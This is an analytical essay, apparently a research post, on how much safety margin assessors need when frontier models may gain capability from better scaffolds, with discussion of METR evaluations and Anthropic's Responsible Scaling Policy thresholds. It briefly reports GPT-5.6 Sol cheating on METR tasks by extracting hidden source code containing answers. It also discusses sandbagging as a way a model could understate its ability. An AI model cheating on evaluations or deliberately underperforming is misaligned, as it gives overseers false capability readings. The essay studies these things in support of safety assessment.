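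Even so, a scaffold that doubled a model's time horizon would be worth about four to seven months of progress. METR has reported that the horizons of leading models doubled about every four months or every seven months, depending on the period.

The complaint about METR's scaffolds came up again in April 2026, when critics argued that the figures on its chart had been too low since Claude Code and Codex came out in 2025. They noted that programmers had seen a sudden improvement late that year, when Opus 4.5 and a major update to Claude Code were released together. Readers pointed out that the critics had overlooked the February comparison, and the critics corrected their article but still found the result surprising.

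Both observations may be right. A programmer who watches an agent and corrects it can benefit a great deal from a convenient product, even if the product adds nothing when the agent works alone. Whether an assessor should count that benefit depends on the threshold. In 2025, METR was concerned with AI that makes researchers more than ten times faster. It argued that this would require automating nearly all engineering, because checking and understanding AI-written code often takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. Tests of agents working alone suit that threshold, but they suit Anthropic's less well, since people and AI working together might double the pace of progress long before AI could do the research by itself.

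### Evidence from newer models

METR now considers Claude Code and Codex among the scaffolds for each new model. This addresses much of the complaint, though METR chooses the scaffold using a small dev set, which may not identify the best one for the longest tasks. As of 16 November 2026, METR had listed no further comparison of scaffolds on *Notes*, its page for informal research. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, but METR reported results only for ReAct.

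*CEO-Bench* (2026), a test of newer models from outside METR, also found no gain from the developers' own scaffolds. Its agents run a simulated company for 500 days and try to end with as much cash as possible. Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, than in a minimal scaffold that gave them only a terminal. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day in the developers' scaffolds. The choice of scaffold still made a large difference, and an assessor who had tested only in Claude Code or Codex would have underestimated both models.

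*PostTrainBench* (2026), whose task is much closer to AI research, fits the small-margin view less well. Agents have to train a base language model further and submit the finished weights. With the same model, the developers' own scaffolds did better than OpenCode, an open-source alternative. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, scored 19.7% in Codex, which had seemed to hold it back on METR's tasks. The model still mattered at least as much as the scaffold. With Claude Code as the scaffold in both cases, a stronger model scored 17.1% and Qwen3 Max scored 7.4%. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs stopped early without valid weights, which *PostTrainBench* attributes to the model rather than the scaffold.

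No scaffold is best on every task, and scaffolds that perform equally well on METR's software tasks may not do so on research tasks. An assessor who wants to use a small margin has to try several scaffolds on tasks like those the threshold covers.

### Using well-trained tasks as a cap

Scaffold comparisons cover only the scaffolds someone has tried. Critics of the overhang argument set a more general limit on the headroom by looking at heavily trained tasks.

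The argument is that after heavy reinforcement learning on "clean" tasks, where success can be checked (such as code that must pass tests), a model's score on those tasks should be close to its best, at least with the amount of computation per attempt that the developer used in training. Developers have had less to train on for "messy" tasks, where success is hard to check, so the model may be capable of much higher scores on them than it currently gets. To be cautious, the assessor assumes that with ideal elicitation the model would do as well on messy tasks as it already does on clean ones, and uses the clean score as an upper limit on the messy score.

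Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours on clean software tasks and 2 hours on messy research tasks. Under this argument, better elicitation could raise the research horizon at most fivefold, to 10 hours. If the danger threshold were 40 hours on research tasks, the model would pass, and the assessor would not have to find the prompt or scaffold that produces the gain.

This argument therefore gives a small margin when clean and messy scores are close together, but a large one when they are far apart. Its advantage over the overhang argument is that the assessor can calculate the limit.

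METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability because it had found that agents rarely do as well outside benchmarks. Agents that solved many hour-long coding problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR also projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead and reached a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a horizon approaching 20 hours would be too low for the catastrophic risks it was considering. Its margin came from comparing a high estimate on clean tasks with the demands of messy work.

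Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds some support for a small margin in assessments of AI research. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, could make its score too low. The paper argues that a model that sandbagged on research in general would be up against "an army of ML engineers" trying to make it better at research. Developers would find it much harder to notice a model that held back only on a few unusual tasks.

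### Where the cap could fail

An assessor cannot use a cap that nobody can measure, which is now a practical problem. METR warns that its current tasks do not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. METR also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

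| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

With a research threshold of 40 hours, the model would pass on the first estimate and fail on the other two. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged the model unable to fully automate AI research, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR also suspected that the wording of prompts affects how often a model cheats, so elicitation can change the cap as well as the score beneath it.

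Where the cap can be measured, it may be too high to help. According to a June progress report by METR (2026), agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at work that required strategic judgment. If a model can do two-week projects of the first kind, the cap on its research ability is also two-week projects, which may already be above the threshold. The cap would still be valid, but the assessor could not use it to clear the model. The assessor would have to argue that elicitation cannot close the whole gap between the two kinds of work, perhaps because strategic judgment is a real limit of the model, and the cap was supposed to make that argument unnecessary.

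The assumption behind the cap may also be less cautious than it appears. Task length is measured in human time, and a model's strengths differ from a person's. A research task that takes a person weeks because it requires reading thousands of papers might be easier for a model than a coding task of the same length. Redwood Research makes the related point that a model's best strategy may be one that no person would think of. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training on human demonstrations would miss strategies like this. Reinforcement learning can find them, but it might not find them all, so even a heavily trained model's clean score could be below its best.

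Extra computation is a more familiar way around the cap. The argument covers elicitation at roughly the budget developers use in training, and its proponents concede that a user who used vastly more computation might reach the abilities of models 6 to 12 months newer. At METR's doubling times of four to seven months, that would make the time horizon roughly 2 to 8 times longer. They regard such spending as impractical, which is reasonable for most customers, but a developer trying to speed up its own research might find the price acceptable.

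The evidence on whether larger budgets improve performance is mixed. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens per task. Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing from a budget four times as large. But in a July survey of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) warns that a score at a fixed budget is not a satisfactory measure if gains do not level off as the budget grows. It quotes the UK AI Security Institute, which limited models to 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests because without the limit they succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

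Much of this benefit depends on being able to check answers, as with LATS and AlphaCode. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which METR also quotes, found that the share of problems solved by at least one of a model's attempts kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. Without an automatic checker, the usual ways of picking an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Heavy spending is therefore likely to raise the clean score more than the messy one. An assessor can allow for this by measuring the clean score at the largest budget a developer would plausibly pay for, though this raises the cap.

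More careful testing cannot solve the problem posed by new training methods. Because reasoning training helped most on tasks such as programming, a cap based on GPT-4o's coding score in mid-2024 would soon have been too low. Supporters of the overhang argument argue that to be sure of a cap, today's testers would have to be better at elicitation than engineers will be several years from now. Redwood Research agrees that a developer probably cannot assemble a test team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. It proposes that developers forecast improvements or repeat the tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests requires that the weights stay on the developers' own servers.

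## The case against any fixed margin: test again, and watch the speed of research

A margin of any size depends on an estimate of how much a finished model will improve. Some evaluators think nobody can forecast elicitation well enough to justify a number, so an assessor should test a model again at intervals, take precautions before the results strictly require them, or measure whether AI is already speeding up research.

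METR ran into the problem in September 2024, when it had brief access to OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, before their release. A small amount of work on the scaffold raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. An assessor in that position has no reliable score to add a margin to. More time would have helped METR measure more of what the models could already do, but it would not have revealed what people would build for reasoning models over the following year.

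Anthropic has moved a long way towards this view. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models, had a numerical margin when it began in 2023, but the 2026 version has none.

### The sixfold buffer of 2023

In the policy's first version, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, mainly to stop a training run from overshooting a danger level. A serious test takes time and may need its own fine-tuning, so a developer can't test continuously while a model trains. Anthropic committed to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the level it was worried about.

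Suppose the worrying level is 600 units of effective compute and the tests give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units gives no warning and can grow to 396 before the next test. That test gives the warning while the model is still below 600, and Anthropic can pause.

In this worst case, training uses up a factor of 4 and leaves a factor of about 1.5 for everything else, including better elicitation. If enhancements add a factor of 3 a year, as Anthropic later estimated informally, that remainder would last about four and a half months. At the tenfold yearly rate that Lifland and colleagues calculated, it would last about two months. Anthropic tested every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, so the remainder would last until the next test at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

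Anthropic handled known techniques differently, counting a model as dangerous if it already had a dangerous ability or could gain one through post-training work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. The work had to use the best methods Anthropic knew at the time, so the rule covered abilities the test had missed but not gains from techniques invented later. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper bound on a generative model's capabilities, and that higher danger levels might need a more conservative buffer because elicitation would keep improving.

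The factor of six is hard to find in the tests. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as fine-tuning an open model to give it a hidden behavior. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic said it chose this conservative level to implement the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting half of the tasks to a factor of six. The buffer also did not yet cover automated AI research, which Anthropic mentioned only in a rough guess at what a later danger level might include.

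The buffer did have a practical use. If Anthropic found that it had under-elicited a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that, because of the buffer, it usually wouldn't have to withdraw the model.

### Headroom without a number

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says that in the first year its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, and that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish one, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval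 between tests from three months to six so that they would not have to rush.

A margin is of little use if the people applying it can't tell whether their tests satisfy it. But the fixed margin restricted Anthropic itself, and dropping it gave the company more freedom.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a verbal standard instead of a number. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" enhancements, meaning techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The policy also left headroom in case someone modified the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or stole it and improved it in the following months. Anthropic admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

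This definition suits theft and misuse better than automated research. Anthropic's researchers are the people most likely to use a model to speed up AI development, and they have custom infrastructure and confidential information. An enhancement that only they could build might take a model over the research threshold without counting as widely accessible.

Anthropic required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods. It used calendar time for the second condition because it had no metric for the gains from these methods. It also required informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation methods might improve before the next round of tests and how the model would then perform.

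Regular testing shortens the period that a margin has to cover, but it doesn't remove the need for one. If enhancements add a factor of 3 a year, a model gains a factor of about 1.7 between tests six months apart. At a factor of 10 a year, it gains about 3.2. A model within that factor of the threshold could cross it before the next test, whether or not the assessor has set a numerical margin.

For automated research, much of the margin in version 2.2 came from using an easier test. Anthropic's two thresholds were the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher and to dramatically accelerate AI progress. It considered both ruled out if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The margin was the difference between a day's programming and a researcher's whole job. Leading models can now do tasks of that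 length, so assessors can no longer use this margin.

Anthropic had planned for some of this uncertainty. If it could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. This rule protects against a poor forecast better than a fixed number does, because it makes the assessor's uncertainty a reason to take precautions.

By February 2026 that uncertainty had become a practical problem. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but wrote that ruling it out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic could therefore start some of the safety work before settling whether the model had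 crossed the threshold.

### A threshold based on the pace of progress

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised the research threshold in April and July. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model or the company's progress can meet the threshold in two ways:

- **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
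- **Acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Neither condition includes a buffer. To apply the replacement condition, an assessor has to judge what the models "would be able to" do. That could include what they would do with a better scaffold, but Anthropic does not specify how much improvement to assume.

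Because of the cost limit, an unchanged model can also cross the threshold by becoming cheaper to run. Suppose a company's research staff cost $1 billion a year, and AI agents could do all their work for $8 billion. The agents would not meet the condition. If the cost of running them halved to $4 billion, they would, even though neither the model nor the scaffold had improved. A margin for this threshold therefore has to allow for falling prices as well as new abilities. A scaffold that makes a model more capable by running it many more times may be too expensive to count at first, but cheap enough a year later.

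Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a year that brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a doubled pace means 81-fold growth in a year. The new pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

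Watching the speed of research has an advantage over testing, because the assessor doesn't have to guess in advance what a new scaffold would add. Anthropic's researchers use the models every day, with the best scaffolds they have, on the work that the threshold concerns. If a new scaffold makes them much faster, the effect should eventually appear in the pace of progress.

The overall pace of research can also hide AI's contribution. Suppose AI makes research much faster while growth in computing power slows, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided in July that this would not meet the threshold, because the steady pace might well persist. That is reasonable as long as the two effects offset each other. But an assessor who watched only the overall pace would miss how much the research already depended on AI, and a further improvement in elicitation could suddenly speed it up.

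Anthropic still repeats its assessments. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and must publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Version 3.4 does not separately require a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation, but the regular reports should bring older models back under review.

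The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans, which include ambitious security projects and comprehensive monitoring of AI development inside the company, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to follow alone. Precautions already in place reduce the harm from wrongly concluding that a model has not yet crossed a threshold. But a correct warning also achieves less if the developer may continue without those precautions.

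### How Anthropic reached its verdicts in 2026

The February Risk Report explicitly allowed for later scaffolds. Anthropic surveyed 16 staff members about Opus 4.6 and asked them to consider the next three months, with modest improvements in scaffolding. This was a kind of margin, measured in time rather than compute, but it was short, since the next report could be due up to six months later.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the use of the survey, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR (2026) recommended better surveys and more leading indicators, meaning measurements that change before research itself speeds up, in the summary of its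 original review. METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but because of other evidence.

The sample of 16 is small, and colleagues who use the same tools and hear the same internal news are likely to make the same mistakes, so their answers are weaker evidence than 16 independent forecasts. Considering only "modest" improvements also leaves out the case where a safety margin is most needed, a scaffold that helps far more than anyone expected.

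Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered the models the company had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the evidence on automated research, which included CoBench, a test of whether a model can find the root cause of problems that people at Anthropic have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, solved reliably.

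| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level at which Anthropic thinks a model could replace its research staff | 85% |

Model 2 scored 22 points below the replacement level of 85%, and two more gains like its last one would close that gap. It scored 12.5 points above Mythos 5, although it was only slightly ahead on Anthropic's broader index of capabilities. Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that were easy for Mythos Preview, so a difference of a few points is probably weak evidence about ability. An assessor can't tell whether 22 points were enough without knowing how much a better scaffold could raise the score of an unchanged model, and one score per model doesn't show that.

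Anthropic also considered what its engineers thought. A substantial number said that AI could replace junior employees within several months, though not senior researchers. Their forecast is another informal allowance for improvement, but it doesn't separate gains due to better scaffolds from gains due to new models.

The other main question was whether AI had doubled the speed of progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It had become less confident in this assessment because models were reaching the top of its task-based tests.

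METR later reviewed the same section, with access to extensive non-public data, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Two careful organisations can therefore disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, even when they look at much of the same evidence.

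Anthropic's system cards are briefer on this point. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research as low. Its summary gives two reasons: the model was well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and its effect on the speed of research was in line with current trends. METR's testing was consistent with this. Both reasons concern the model's performance at the time and make no allowance for later scaffolds.

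Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two releases of 9 November are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a document for its planned share offering, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. The card was about one model, while the filing was about the future models and overall rate of progress that Anthropic expected.

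The filing therefore looks ahead mainly to new models, and doesn't directly address whether Mythos 5.2 itself could cross the threshold in a better scaffold. The distinction between new and existing models may also affect oversight, because Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. Version 3.4 defines that as a model Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. A determination about future models doesn't obviously put Mythos 5.2 in that category.

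### Does acceleration come too late to be a warning?

The main objection to watching the speed of research is that by the time a developer can measure an acceleration, the models are already helping to build their successors. Some precautions also take a long time to prepare. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that securing models at a higher danger level would require new research and "multiple years of advance planning". A developer that starts such work only when the pace of progress has doubled will probably finish it too late.

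The 2026 verdicts suggest how long the delay could be. If the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, as METR thinks plausible, Anthropic's determination on 10 November came almost four months later. At twice the normal pace, about eight months of normal progress would happen in that time.

Part of the delay arises because a trend is hard to measure while it is changing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview used the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The size of the acceleration depended on where Anthropic placed the start of the new trend. Progress was 1.86 times as fast as before, just short of a doubling, if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had to decide what had caused the change, and it believed that AI assistance had not produced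 the jump to Mythos Preview. More models would make the trend clearer, but the assessor would have to wait for them.

Supporters of this approach can reply that a doubling is supposed to come well before the real danger. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is most worried about a self-reinforcing acceleration in which effective compute grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. It describes the doubling as a potential early warning. On this reading, Anthropic has moved the safety margin into the threshold, which it has set below the level it fears most.

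How much room that leaves depends on the normal pace of progress. Version 3.4 uses ninefold yearly growth in effective compute as an illustration, and Redwood Research estimates about 15-fold. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for more computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informal estimate of 3 for post-training enhancements.

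| Normal yearly growth | Growth at a doubled pace | Factor remaining before thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 81 times | about 12 |
| 15 times | 225 times | about 4 |
| 35 times | about 1,200 times | none |

With the highest baseline, the early warning would come only when growth had reached the bottom of the range Anthropic fears. The calculation also has the uncertainty that made a fixed buffer hard to defend. If post-training enhancements had added a factor of 10 a year instead of 3, the baseline would have been about 118-fold and a doubling would have meant almost 14,000-fold growth. An assessor who measures progress with a benchmark index avoids this multiplication, but has to decide how points on the index relate to danger.

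A stronger reply is that Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the acceleration to happen. The threshold covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes, and the November determination rested on an expectation. A developer can also start its precautions early, as Anthropic did with its sabotage reports, so that a late measurement of the acceleration does less harm.

I would put more weight on this reply if the expectation came with a published forecast. To expect a doubling, an assessor has to predict how much future models and elicitation will help, and critics of fixed margins consider that prediction too unreliable. An informal forecast can still justify early precautions, since a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary work, but it is a much weaker basis for saying that a model is safe.

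Without a fixed number, the developer also has a great deal of discretion. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model can usually find a reason why it doesn't. In the later *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about automated research.

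Anthropic's record supports some of this concern. It revised the wording of the threshold twice in less than five months, and the July revision ruled out one way of crossing it. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". The concern and Anthropic's explanation may both be right. A fixed margin would have made a convenient change easier to notice but would not have prevented one, since Anthropic also removed its sixfold buffer.

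Outside reviewers can limit this discretion if they see enough of the evidence. METR did so to some extent in its November review, where it published a different view of whether the July models had crossed the threshold. But the review appeared almost four months after the date it covered. A reviewer who is meant to give a warning would need access while the developer is still deciding.

Early precautions help only if the developer completes them. In August, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to finishing all the measures it had planned for this threshold, and doubted they would be enough even when finished. The case against a fixed margin is weakest in that situation, because the developer lacks both a known distance from the threshold and the protections meant to make that distance matter less.

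Repeated testing and observation also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once someone steals or publishes the weights, the developer can no longer restrict the model or see what research people do with it. An assessor therefore still has to estimate future gains beforehand, even if the estimate is unreliable.

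## How much new scaffolds have raised the scores of unchanged models

To estimate how much a finished model could still improve, an assessor can start with how much earlier models improved after they were finished. The cleanest evidence comes from comparisons in which only the scaffold changes. METR's two comparisons, one with GPT-4 and a later one with Claude Code and Codex, found small gains or none. Other groups' results range from a near doubling of the score to a clear loss, sometimes on the same test.

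### Machine-learning tasks

One of the largest recent gains is on CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The agent installs the software, runs it and answers questions about the output. The team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard had built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models on this test on equal terms. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. The gain did not come from a bigger budget, since the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* list a run at $169 in CORE-Agent and $87 in Claude Code, though neither figure allows for savings from cached input.

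The Claude Code score then rose to 95%, but the last 17 points came from corrected grading. Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted the Claude Code runs, found that the grader rejected answers over tiny rounding differences and that some questions had more than one valid reading. The team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed one task that nobody could reproduce because its dataset had disappeared from the web. The post gives no regraded score for CORE-Agent, so the scaffold's effect under the corrected rules could be larger or smaller than 36 points.

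Claude Code also raised the scores of Sonnet 4.5 (from 44% to 62%) and Sonnet 4 (from 33% to 47%), but Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent (51%) than in Claude Code (42%). The team wasn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 had scored nine points below the older Opus 4.1. When a newer and generally stronger model scores below its predecessor on one test, an assessor should suspect that the scaffold is the cause.

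*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without seeing the original code. Most models stopped early, saying that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers therefore built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which prevented models from stopping before the 12-hour limit and prompted them to work in small steps. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the one model that had not usually stopped early, fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, reversing their ranking.

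An older comparison shows the same problem with early stopping. *MLE-bench* consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts contests in predictive modelling, and an agent succeeds if its entry would have won a medal. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on it in three scaffolds. The model won medals in 0.8% of attempts with MLAB, 4.4% with OpenHands and 8.7% with AIDE. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds, and their runs sometimes ended within minutes. AIDE, which was built for Kaggle, kept prompting the model to improve its solution for 24 hours or until it had produced 500 versions. GPT-4o's score with AIDE was about ten times its score with MLAB, though still below 10%.

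Later scaffolds have achieved much higher medal rates, but usually with newer models, so it is hard to tell how much the scaffold contributed. *MARS* (2026) allows a few comparisons on the same model. Its percentages are consistent with a set of 15 competitions, the number in Chan and colleagues' hardest group. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a scaffold called AIRA-dojo won medals in 20% of attempts and Famou-Agent in 33%. With Gemini 3 Pro, AIRA-dojo won medals in 31% and Leeroo in 40%. With DeepSeek-R1, ML-Master and InternAgent tied at 24%. On these figures, a better scaffold raised the medal rate roughly as much as a new generation of Gemini did. But the *MARS* team ran AIRA-dojo on its own computers, while the other results come from the public leaderboard, and a gap of 13 points on 15 competitions is only two medals.

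### How a search scaffold works

AIDE, AIRA-dojo and ML-Master are search scaffolds. They have the model write many versions of a program, measure each one and use the results to decide which version to work on next. METR built a simple one, KernelAgent, for METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor, and faster kernels let a developer train more with the same chips. Each task in the test, KernelBench, supplies working code, and the agent has to write a faster version that gives the same output. KernelAgent proceeds as follows:

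1. It gives the model the original code, with documentation for two languages used to program graphics processors, and starts eight attempts in parallel.
2. When an attempt finishes, it runs the new code, checks the output against the original's and measures the speed.
3. It picks a starting point from the original code and all the attempts finished so far, using their measured speeds to guide the choice.
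4. It asks the model for a new attempt based on that starting point.
5. It repeats this for 300 attempts (40 for o1, which cost eight times as much), then keeps the fastest correct version. If nothing beats the original, it keeps the original.

The average speedup achieved with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, counting the best result for each task, rose from 1.05 times in the original KernelBench study to 1.81 times in METR's. METR attributed this mainly to the scaffold and better prompts, but it also spent up to $35 per task instead of about $1. Speed was still improving after 200 to 300 attempts. The project took about four weeks of an engineer's time, which METR considered very little compared with what faster kernels are worth.

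Other search scaffolds differ mainly in step 3. According to *FML-bench* (2026), AIRA uses Monte Carlo tree search. Each program is a point in a tree, and the programs that the model makes by modifying it are its branches. The standard rule for choosing a branch gives each one the value

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, n is the number of times the search has tried that branch, N is the number of times it has tried all the branches from that point, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. Suppose the search has made ten tries: nine on branch A, which averages 0.8, and one on branch B, which scored 0.6. With c = 0.5, A has a value of about 1.05 and B about 1.36, so the search returns to B. This keeps it from polishing one decent idea forever. *ML-Master* (2025) changes step 4 as well, by showing the model the results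 of earlier attempts on the same branch and on neighbouring ones.

Like LATS and AlphaCode, these scaffolds need a quick way to check each attempt. Even when they have one, running them for longer may add little. For example, *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a successor to AIRA that beat 81.5% of human competitors on average after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours.

The main machine-learning comparisons are below.

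| Model | Test | Scaffolds | Score | Compute | Months since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MLE-bench | MLAB to AIDE | 0.8% to 8.7% | 24-hour limit for both; MLAB often stopped early | 2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, best result | KernelBench | original to KernelAgent | 1.05× to 1.81× | about $1 to $35 per task | 2 to 9 |
| o3-mini | PaperBench | BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | 2.6% to 8.5% | 12-hour limit, then the full 12 hours | 2 |
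| o1 | PaperBench | BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | 13.2% to 24.4% | as above | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PaperBench | BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | 21.0% to 16.1% | as above | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Bench | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 51% to 42% | $332 per run in Claude Code | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 42% to 78% | $169 to $87 per run | under 1 |

### Coding tasks

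For years the standard coding test was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes 500 real bugs in Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that a good scaffold could add up to 20%. GPT-4o scored 23% in one scaffold and 33% in another, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 62% to 70% with a custom one. DeepSeek reported 58% for its R1 model in a scaffold called Agentless, but the same model scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call those tools at all, so part of the gap came from spurious failures of the kind METR tells testers to fix. Epoch AI later estimated that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

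According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation overhauled its scaffold, test environment and token limits in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. Epoch AI changed all three at once, so the scaffold's contribution is unknown. The earlier scores had underestimated the models, even though Epoch AI specialises in running benchmarks.

Tests from 2026 mostly show smaller differences. Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its team ran six models in a simple scaffold of its own, Terminus 2, and also ran each model in its developer's scaffold.

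| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% | −8.1 |

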